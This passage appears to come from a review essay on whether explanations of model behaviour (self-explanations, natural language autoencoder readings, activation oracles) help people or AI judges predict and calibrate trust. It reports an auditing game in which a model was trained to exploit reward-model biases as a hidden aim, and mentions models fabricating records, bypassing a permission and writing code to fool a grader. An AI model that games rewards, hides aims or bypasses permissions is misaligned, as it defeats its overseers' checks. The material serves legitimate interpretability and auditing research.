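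There may also have been fewer than 700 judgements per phase. Thirteen of the 14 percentages in the table above are even, which would be expected with 50 questions per row but very unlikely with 100. With 350 judgements per phase, the interval would run from about −5 to +9.

Hong and Roth say in their abstract that self-explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and AI judges. "Consistently" is too strong for the human results, where accuracy fell on one set of questions and didn't change on another. Later in the paper they describe the results much more accurately, calling the improvements modest and uneven and acknowledging that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

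### Explanation or practice?

Every participant did the phase without explanations first, so some of the gain could have come from repetition, as in the CLIP steering study. Tiredness could have reduced the gain. The experiment had no group that answered everything twice without explanations, which would have shown how much repetition contributes.

Hase and Bansal used the same order and argued that any improvement in their second round must be due to the explanations. Their results give some reason to doubt this. They tested five quite different explanation methods on altered inputs, and accuracy rose with all five, by 2.5 to 9.5 points, though only one rise was significant. All five methods may help a little, but seeing the same questions a second time would produce the same pattern. That second look would need to add only two points to account for Hong and Roth's entire gain.

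Repetition is less likely to explain the whole rise in confidence, which was 29% of the scale's range. In the trait-score study of 246 people, the control group's belief in its own predictive ability rose by only about 7% of the range.

However, the instructions could have contributed. One of their sample answers for the first phase came from a participant who was mostly guessing, while the participants in the second-phase samples all made firm predictions from the explanation. The guidelines also described the explanation as the model's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the example screen shows an explanation of the first answer, ending "So the answer is no." Anyone who took the guidelines literally would have thought the explanation gave the answer they had to predict. They would have been very confident, and wrong whenever GPT-4 answered the follow-up question differently from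 the first.

### Why AI judges seemed to gain so much more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two AI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and just over 0.15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.02 for people.

The judges' averages include explanations by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, while people saw only GPT-4's. This difference isn't the reason for the gap, since the judges gained 0.30 and 0.17 on GPT-4's explanations alone.

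A difference in scoring explains more of it. People had to answer every question, whereas the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error. GPT-4.1 declined about 35% of the questions about GPT-4 without explanations and 18% with them. A judge that only became more willing to guess would therefore appear much more accurate, even if it chose every extra answer at random.

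The figures below are simple averages over the published conditions for GPT-4's explanations. They are approximate because a few rows in the source tables list more correct answers than the judge attempted.

| Who predicted GPT-4's answers | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who had to answer | 61% | 63% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, refusals counted as wrong | 55% | 72% | 17 |
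| GPT-4.1, refusals counted as half right | 72% | 81% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, only questions it answered | 84% | 87% | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals counted as wrong | 44% | 74% | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals counted as half right | 68% | 82% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, only questions it answered | 84% | 86% | 2 |

Counting each refusal as half right, as if the judge had guessed at random, is the closest match to the rule for people. It cuts both judges' gains roughly in half. The true gains under the rule for people are probably even smaller, because a judge made to answer would usually do better than chance.

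The rows for answered questions look almost exactly like the human result, but they understate the judges' improvement. With explanations, the judges answered many questions they had previously declined, presumably the harder ones, and stayed about as accurate. So the judges probably gained more than people did (roughly 9 to 15 points, compared with 2), though the difference is smaller than the headline averages suggest.

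The judges may be better at extracting information from a paragraph, or they may use it differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up that used only AI judges, had a judge read a model's step-by-step reasoning and then predict answers to questions about short passages. Reasoning by Llama 3 raised the share of exact matches by 24 percentage points when the judge was predicting Llama 3's answers, and by 18 points on average for other models' answers, so most of the benefit must have come from information about the passage and not about Llama. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) similarly reports that AI judges working on film reviews mostly solved the task themselves instead of predicting the model's errors.

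Judges and people also disagreed a lot about individual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as the human participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% of the time with them. The stronger judge agreed with people about 57% of the time in both phases. Two predictors that are right 63% and 80% of the time would agree on 0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20, or 58%, of yes/no questions if their errors were independent. The judges agreed with people at about that rate, so they were poor guides to which questions a person would get wrong.

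In 2023, Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4 and people. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4's kappa with people was 0.49, almost the same as people's kappa with one another (0.50). By comparison, 60% agreement on yes/no questions corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2 if both answers are equally common.

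Chen and colleagues asked annotators who had passed a qualification exam what an explanation logically implied about a new question, and let them answer that it implied nothing. Hong and Roth asked people to guess what GPT-4 would answer, so their guesses also depended on their hunches about GPT-4. This difference probably matters, because an AI judge may be a fair substitute for a person in working out what a text implies but still predict that person's guesses poorly. In their follow-up, Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely AI judges' predictions match human ones.

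## Free-text readings of activations, tested on AI readers

A verbaliser's reading, such as "User wants approval, not analysis" for the restaurant chatbot, is the kind of explanation with the least evidence from human studies, though it looks like the easiest kind for a non-specialist to use. A limited literature search found no controlled study in which people used readings from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an activation oracle, though one may exist. Researchers have instead tested whether the readings help AI readers, even though the AI judges in the self-explanation study were poor at predicting which questions people would get wrong.

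Overlapping teams published two such tests, in May and August 2026. AI agents given NLA readings were better at finding a planted flaw, but AI readers given the same kind of readings were no better at predicting what a model would do.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It gets the description but not the activation, and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation.

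Plain copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it hasn't been trained to take an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore train both copies on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text up to the cut and summarises what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser is then trained to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude sees only the text, so at this stage the NLA is learning to repeat Claude's guesses.

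Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. Suppose activations were only two numbers long (the figures are invented):

- The activation is (0.6, 0.8).
- From one description, the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.
- From another, it produces (0, 1). The squared distance is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40.
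- Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the one that scored 0.08.

The same step adjusts the reconstructor so that it gets closer next time. The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance to the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance to the mean activation)

If those averages were 0.08 and 0.32, the score would be 0.75. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

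This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers began to write garbled text even as their scores rose. A penalty for straying from the warm-start style helps keep the descriptions readable, though their writing quality still fell during training. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens per activation, so a complete set of readings for a 300-token reply would run to 150,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

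### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, for example because they told the model to talk about quantum mechanics. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wanted questions that a reader couldn't answer just by guessing the nearby text. They had Claude split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The oracle had to answer the question from the activations of the earlier part.

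Asking an oracle questions is convenient, but it can invent an answer based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and it made up a rationale about memorable brand names. They found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's. Simple rewordings of a question also shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

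An oracle's written answer can also leave out information that its output probabilities contain. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen, a family of open models, often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of detecting sycophancy, one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when a sycophantic case was compared with a non-sycophantic one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. This is an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Software can use these probabilities, but a person reading the oracle's answer sees only "No", which doesn't help them tell the cases apart.

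### A planted flaw that readings helped to find

The May test reused the hidden aim from the 2025 auditing game that human teams had played. The target model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training texts included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use NLA readings, SAE features or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, rather than just list odd habits.

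Agents with an NLA could win without any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, then found readings in which the chocolate was described as a known reward-model bias. SAE features didn't reliably help. They corresponded to single biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not to the idea that connected them.

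NLA readings raised the agent's win rate when it could search all the training data. But when it could search only the pretraining texts, it usually found the Oxford documents there almost at once, and the readings were close to a distraction. The readings also didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

The set-up made the flaw easier to find than an unknown one would be. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Without the earlier work, an auditor would have had to try several layers, which would have taken considerable resources, or pick the right one by luck.

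The verbaliser also began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights held traces of the Oxford documents. This is fair, because an auditor of a real model would copy it in the same way. But when a reading mentions reward-model bias, some of that may come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation.

The grading may also have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric that the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the older rubric undervalued such evidence, but it benefits agents whose tools read internals.

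### Predicting what an edit will do

The August test is closer to the prediction tasks in the human studies. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, an automated process that looks for odd behaviour nobody planted, mostly in real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and measures which edits change the behaviour.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function that took two numbers named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random number below "max", so given 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the same mistake in 1 of 30.

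Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true only if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false only if it changed the rate by 15 or less, which excludes borderline cases. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

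Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the reader, then saw the conversation and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also call a tool up to five times. Each call to the NLA or the SAE covered up to 32 positions in the text, so the reader could collect up to 160 NLA readings before answering.

| Tool added to the transcript | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
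| Activation oracle | −0.005 |
| NLA | −0.012 |
| SAE feature descriptions | −0.005 |

A change of −0.012 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one true and one false claim, the reader ranked about 12 fewer pairs correctly. All three 95% intervals include zero, so the tools had no clear effect in either direction. The result held for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. Changing the number of calls or positions made no real difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 work on the prompts overnight.

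The reader did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, according to one reading, Gemma was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which correctly suggested that the names mattered. But other readings left out important information or were misleading, and the resulting losses offset the gains.

The readings almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the transcript usually showed both already. The reader needed to know whether the first caused the second. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, an AI judge found an explicit statement of cause in the NLA's output only 0.6% of the time.

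There may have been little room to improve, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. But the reader had to be barred from changing the prompt or the activations, because otherwise it could have run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

### Why the same tool can pass one test and fail the other

A planted flaw tends to make the readings mention things unrelated to the prompt. If a user asks for an omelette recipe and the reading mentions reward models, an auditor has an obvious lead. In most of the CHIVE cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, like the name "max". A reading that mentions it looks like any other reading, and the reader still has to work out which of the many things mentioned was the cause.

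The tests also require different skills. An auditor can use a reading that only suggests an idea, but the CHIVE reader already has the idea and must judge whether it is right.

*Would this change your answer?* questions whether NLAs are needed even for producing ideas. Its researchers described four puzzling behaviours that NLA readings had helped to explain, leaving out the causes. They asked two older Claude models for five guesses about each behaviour, ten times per model. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 tries in every case. For the English messages answered in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in 9 of 10 tries, and Opus 4.5 in 3 of 10.

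This makes the Russian case weaker evidence that the readings were necessary. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and could have unintentionally included the most telling details. An investigator facing a new fault wouldn't know which details to include.

How much a reading helps also depends on the reader. In Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions, so the same descriptions would have helped Opus much less.

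CHIVE trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI readers predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. I don't think we can tell from either result whether people would be helped or misled. Most people would understand less from a page of code than Opus 4.8 would, so a reading could help them more, but they may also be less able to tell when it is wrong.

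Better NLAs may not solve the prediction problem. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, an AI reader had to judge from an NLA reading whether the mark had caused the error. None of their improvements to NLAs raised the score on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Alternatively, current tools may miss information that is there.

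Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. A recent card says that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. According to the post that accompanied *Would this change your answer?*, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and reading activations provides limited evidence for that. The post recommends treating such causal claims as only suggestive. Three of its four authors had also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to play the tools down.

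The post also gives reasons why the tools might do better in Anthropic's own investigations. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated than misreading a function, and may have a clearer representation for a tool to find. But most of the system-card cases lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the readings added.

### Pointing at the evidence

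Before verbalisers became common, *ALMANACS* (2023) tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict how other language models would respond to questions on safety-related topics. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation, including the models' own rationalisations and scores for the most influential words. Averaged across topics, none led to better predictions than giving GPT-4 no explanation.

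Later work found large gains for some kinds of explanation and hardly any for others. In their June 2026 follow-up, Hong and Roth also compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which they made by altering parts of a passage to find which ones most affected the model's answer about it. The AI reader, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to another question on the same passage. These attributions concern the input text rather than the activations, so they are only roughly comparable to a verbaliser's readings.

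The gains below are in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, averaged over three models:

| Explanation given to the AI reader | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| That sentence plus the most influential word | 8.6 |
| The model's explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
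| The influential text, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| The most influential word alone | −0.3 |

The reader already had the whole passage, so quoting a sentence from it added no information. The quote helped by drawing the reader's attention to that sentence. Rewriting the same evidence as fluent prose lost most of the gain. A verbaliser's output also tends to be a loose paraphrase, so a person might get more from a display that highlights the relevant part of the conversation than from a verbaliser. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

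Even the best explanations made some predictions worse. For one passage, step-by-step reasoning named the man suspected of a poisoning. The reader had predicted that name without the reasoning, but switched to predicting no answer with it. For another passage, by contrast, the reasoning stated that the text described an Office of Western Medicine, not the Eastern one in the question, and the reader correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

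### What could mislead a person

Wrong details are the most obvious danger. When another AI model checked the claims that an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about texts, it judged about 64% of claims about a text's theme to be correct, but only 28% of claims naming a particular person or work and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. This is a problem for human readers because specific statements usually sound better informed than general ones.

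Because of this pattern, the NLA's developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, advise reading for themes instead of individual claims, and taking a specific claim more seriously if it recurs at several positions in the text. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of various passages, recurring claims were more likely to be true.

They could check this only for claims about the text, whereas an auditor wants to know what the model was thinking. Repetition across neighbouring positions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one verbaliser produces all of these readings from similar activations, so it can repeat a mistake.

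A reading may also restate the nearby text. NLAs sometimes quote the passage word for word, and the reward encourages this to the extent that quoting helps the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that got only the last 12 tokens of a text and no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance in Qwen's activations. The finished NLAs in the May paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but they were for other models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the result shows that a high score doesn't require any insight beyond the text.

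*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. The study used the NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. The reconstructor chose between descriptions by how closely the activation rebuilt from each one matched the original activation. It chose the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false.

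With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. The test also treats the NLA's own description as true, although it could contain errors. A person might do better, because the false claims were about the conversation and a careful reader could check them against the transcript. Nobody can check claims about the model's intentions that way, and Denamganaï did not test them.

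In a more drastic experiment, researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false descriptions of each text, which they had asked Claude to write instead of its best guesses. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, nearly as much as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible given the text.

One reason the false descriptions carried so much information is that Claude had usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word accounts for a large part of the score. The false statements may also vary with the topic in ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode but a human reader would not.

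The normal NLA in that experiment wasn't reliable either. The share of its statements that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training, while its reconstruction score rose. This was a small model with limited training data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes can't help identify anything.

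### Fewer false claims, but vaguer ones

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy score to the verbaliser's reward. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the score by comparing each description with the text and with several likely continuations of it. When they used this score throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer.

One of their texts announces a Korean-language event and mentions Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. That is correct, but anyone reading the text would already know it. When the researchers trained for 500 steps without the reward and then 50 with it, the claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

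Oracles can be made more accurate by discarding answers they don't give consistently. In a test where a model conceals a secret word, the oracle studied by Bauer and colleagues named the right word 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only the answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right. But this left an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

Of these tests, another by Bazzani and Mossing comes closest to catching a chatbot's errors. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the model invented a record without admitting it. Some NLA readings from the invented passages used phrases such as "mock license records". Readings from honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time. The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLAs,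 but a reading that flags an invented record could help someone who has no other way of knowing it is fake.

The accuracy reward doesn't train an NLA to give such warnings. The reward's judge is instructed to ignore any claim about the model's inner state, because the text can't confirm or refute it.

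## Whether trust and confidence rise without accuracy

A common worry is that explanations make people trust a model more, or feel surer of their own judgement, without making them better at judging the model. Few of the human studies can test this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the clearest test, but the explanations it tested didn't come from activations.

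In the table below, a dash means that the study has no comparison with people who lacked the explanation.

| Explanation | People | Trust | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy measured after people saw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait scores for a system prompt (Karny and colleagues, 2025) | 80 | 0.47 points higher than controls on a 7-point scale, but no clear difference in how much it rose | No clear difference | Not measured with the chart | No |
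| Trait scores during a chat (Karny and colleagues, 2026) | 246 | Rose significantly only in controls (by 0.27 points) | Rose significantly only in controls (by 0.41 points) | Ratings closer to the scores (d = −0.36) | Yes |
| GPT-4's explanations of its own answers (Hong and Roth) | 28 | Not measured | Up 1.17 points on a 5-point scale | Up 2 percentage points | Yes |
| Images of a classifier's features (Wong and colleagues) | Crowd workers | – | – | 63% for a sparse model, 36% for a dense one | Yes |
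| SAE tools (Labarta and colleagues; Kerrigan and colleagues; *ConceptViz*) | 8, 5 and 12 | – | – | – | Only in the study of eight |

Of these studies, only the self-explanation study fits well with the worry that trust and confidence rise without accuracy. The study that reported higher trust can't show that accuracy failed to rise too. In the study of 246 people, agreement with the scores improved, with no sign of added confidence.

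The confidence column also combines people's confidence in single predictions, which Hong and Roth's study measured, with their confidence in their general ability to predict the model. Someone can feel sure about a particular answer and still think they understand chatbots poorly.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Whether a rise in trust is good depends on which outputs people come to trust. Suppose the woman with the restaurant plan asks her chatbot 100 questions about leases and licences, and it gets 60 right. She estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, and acts on any answer that she rates at 60% or more. Without an explanation she has no idea, so she says 50% every time. The table compares two explanations that she might see (all the figures are invented):

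| | Rating of the 60 right answers | Rating of the 40 wrong answers | Average rating | Answers she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Raises trust in every answer | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Raises trust in right answers only | 70% | 50% | 62% | 60 right, 0 wrong |

If a questionnaire recorded only her average trust, the explanation that raised every rating would look better, although it led her to act on 40 wrong answers. To measure her judgement, we can count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the squared distance of her ratings from those values. This error is 0.25 without an explanation. Her judgement doesn't improve with the explanation that raises every rating, because the error is still 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25. The error falls to 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.154 with the explanation that raises only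 the ratings of right answers.

An equal rise in trust for every answer can still be justified when people start out too distrustful. If an explanation moved all her ratings from 50% to 60%, they would match the chatbot's real success rate. The error would fall slightly, to 0.24, but she still couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured these two kinds of improvement separately. For expected calibration error, they grouped answers by rating and compared the average rating in each group with the share of answers that were right. This differs from the calibration error in the trait-score studies. They also measured AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, which is the same measure as the AUROC used to test activation oracles.

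The restaurant example shows why both measures are needed. The explanation that raises every rating to 70% has an expected calibration error of only 10 points, because 60% of the answers were right, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The explanation that raises trust only in right answers has an AUC of 1, but its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 points, because she rates right answers 30 points too low and wrong ones 50 points too high. Someone using only expected calibration error would choose the first explanation, even though it doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

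The trust question in the study of 80 chatbot designers can't capture this distinction. Participants read a reminder that models can be sycophantic or honest, then gave a single rating of their trust in their own chatbot as a whole. But the 42 people in the chart group saw different charts. If those whose charts showed more sycophancy trusted their chatbots less, that would be some evidence that the charts helped people judge how much to trust them, at least if the scores were accurate. Karny and colleagues don't report this comparison.

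Hong and Roth's averages suggest that explanations made people more confident in their wrong predictions too. With explanations, 63.4% of predictions were right, and average confidence was 4.38 out of 5. Even if people had given every right prediction a 5, their confidence in the wrong ones would still have averaged (4.38 − 0.634 × 5) ÷ 0.366, or about 3.3. That is slightly above the 3.21 they averaged across all predictions before seeing any explanation. This comparison assumes that people didn't start out more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones.

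*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a fact-checking study, reported people's confidence separately for right and wrong judgements. People had low confidence when they judged claims without help. When they had retrieved evidence, a language model's explanation or both, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Explanations left people less confident than retrieved evidence did, on both right and wrong judgements. Misplaced confidence is therefore not limited to explanations, and almost any supporting material may produce it.

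Explanations may also make readers rely less on a model's wrong answer. Hong and Roth measured how often their AI judges repeated GPT-4's first answer when predicting its answer to a follow-up question. When the first answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, explanations reduced this repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points. On follow-ups that reversed a condition, explanations changed the rate by only about 2 points. The judges were AI models, not people, and repeating the first answer can be the correct prediction.

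### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested directly whether longer explanations make people more confident. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and each person estimated the probability that the answer was right for 40 exam or trivia questions. The explanations came in three lengths:

- A bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", typically 9 words long.
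- A short explanation of typically 24 to 34 words.
- A long explanation of typically 64 to 115 words.

At each length, the model sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers rotated these nine styles across the questions so that no style appeared mainly with easy or hard questions.

People were more confident after short explanations than after bare statements, and more confident still after long ones. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference between them as if there was one.

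Word count may not be the only cause. The short explanations gave a reason, which the bare statements didn't, and the long explanations often gave more. People may have been responding to the extra reasons, in which case padding would have had less effect. The design also partly explains the low AUCs. Because the styles rotated, the model was as likely to sound sure about a wrong answer as about a right one, which made its tone misleading.

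When 122 other people read the models' ordinary explanations, they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers achieved an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording did reflect the model's internal probability. They kept only the ratings where the tone happened to match that probability, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the models' real success rate, and their AUC was higher than with ordinary explanations for all three models. This was a simulation from existing ratings, and nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording in this way. It is still good evidence that information from inside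 a model can make people's trust more accurate once it is put in plain words. The result applies to activation-grounded explanations only by analogy, because the probabilities come from the model's output, not its activations.

In the exam experiments, matching the wording to the model's probability helped people judge when to trust the model, but it didn't make the answers they chose themselves more accurate. They usually lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who can look up a doubtful answer or ask an expert could benefit much more from knowing which answers to doubt.

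One hypothesis is that length has the same effect with activation-grounded explanations. If so, a verbaliser's paragraph about the restaurant reply would make people more confident than "sycophantic 0.7" would, even if the paragraph were wrong. In the human studies, confidence rose with GPT-4's paragraphs but not with charts of trait scores, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and questions about confidence, so the comparison is weak evidence.

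### Explanations with no information

People are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even when the reason conveys nothing ("Can I go first, because I need to be first?"). Eiband, Buschek and Krémer looked for a similar effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They had 30 people use a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain no information. The results suggested that placebic explanations can produce about as much trust as real ones.

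That result is tentative because the study had only 30 people. If each group had ten people, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. People could therefore have trusted the real explanations considerably more without the study detecting it.

Controls that do nothing can have a similar effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), a review, describes an experiment that gave people buttons that supposedly used AI to regulate their social media content. The buttons didn't change the content, but they made people feel more in control and trust the system more. The review found 27 publications that dealt with placebo effects in studies of this kind, and only four compared a sham system with a working one.

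This may explain why chatbot designers who saw a chart had higher trust, if the chart caused it. Because the chart didn't raise people's confidence in their predictions, Karny and colleagues suggest that it may have raised trust by making people feel more comfortable or less uncertain.

But poor explanations don't always reassure people. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier's decisions with explanations. People significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human.

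These findings are compatible if people react to visible signs of a fault. An empty sentence about a recommended meal gives them nothing to object to, but an explanation that points to an irrelevant part of a picture looks like a mistake even when the classifier's answer is right. Explanations read from activations could fail in either way, though this too is a hypothesis. A vague reading such as "the model is considering the user's needs" might reassure people without informing them, while an accurate but strange feature description might make them distrust a chatbot that is working well.

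### The appeal of inner workings

Activation-grounded explanations may also appeal to people because they come from inside the model. The closest evidence is from psychology. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had 81 people with no neuroscience training read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a reason for this, while the bad one only restated it. Some versions of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and brain areas, which added nothing to the argument.

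People rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and made little difference to good ones. Students on an introductory neuroscience course were also more satisfied with bad explanations when those explanations mentioned the brain, but experts were not.

Later experiments support this result. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) also found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and that adding pictures of brains had no further effect. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people in several sciences' worth of examples preferred explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these are irrelevant. Explanations of a chatbot's reply in terms of its activations also mention more basic processes. But these experiments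 measured how satisfying people found an explanation, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without trusting the thing explained or acting on it.

If the effect applies here too, people would find a weak explanation of the restaurant reply more convincing when it is labelled as a reading of the model's activations than when the same words are presented as an ordinary comment. The experts' results suggest that interpretability researchers might be less swayed by the label than ordinary users. None of the human studies compared here tested either prediction.

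The study of 246 people gives some reason to doubt that a display of a model's inner workings automatically persuades people. Many people in the display groups evidently didn't copy the scores before the chat, although they could have. If errors were normally distributed, the effect of d = −0.49 implies that about 3 in 10 people in these groups did worse than the average person without a display. Participants rated the updating display as more "leading edge" but less clear than the static one. Still, seeing a display didn't measurably raise their confidence.

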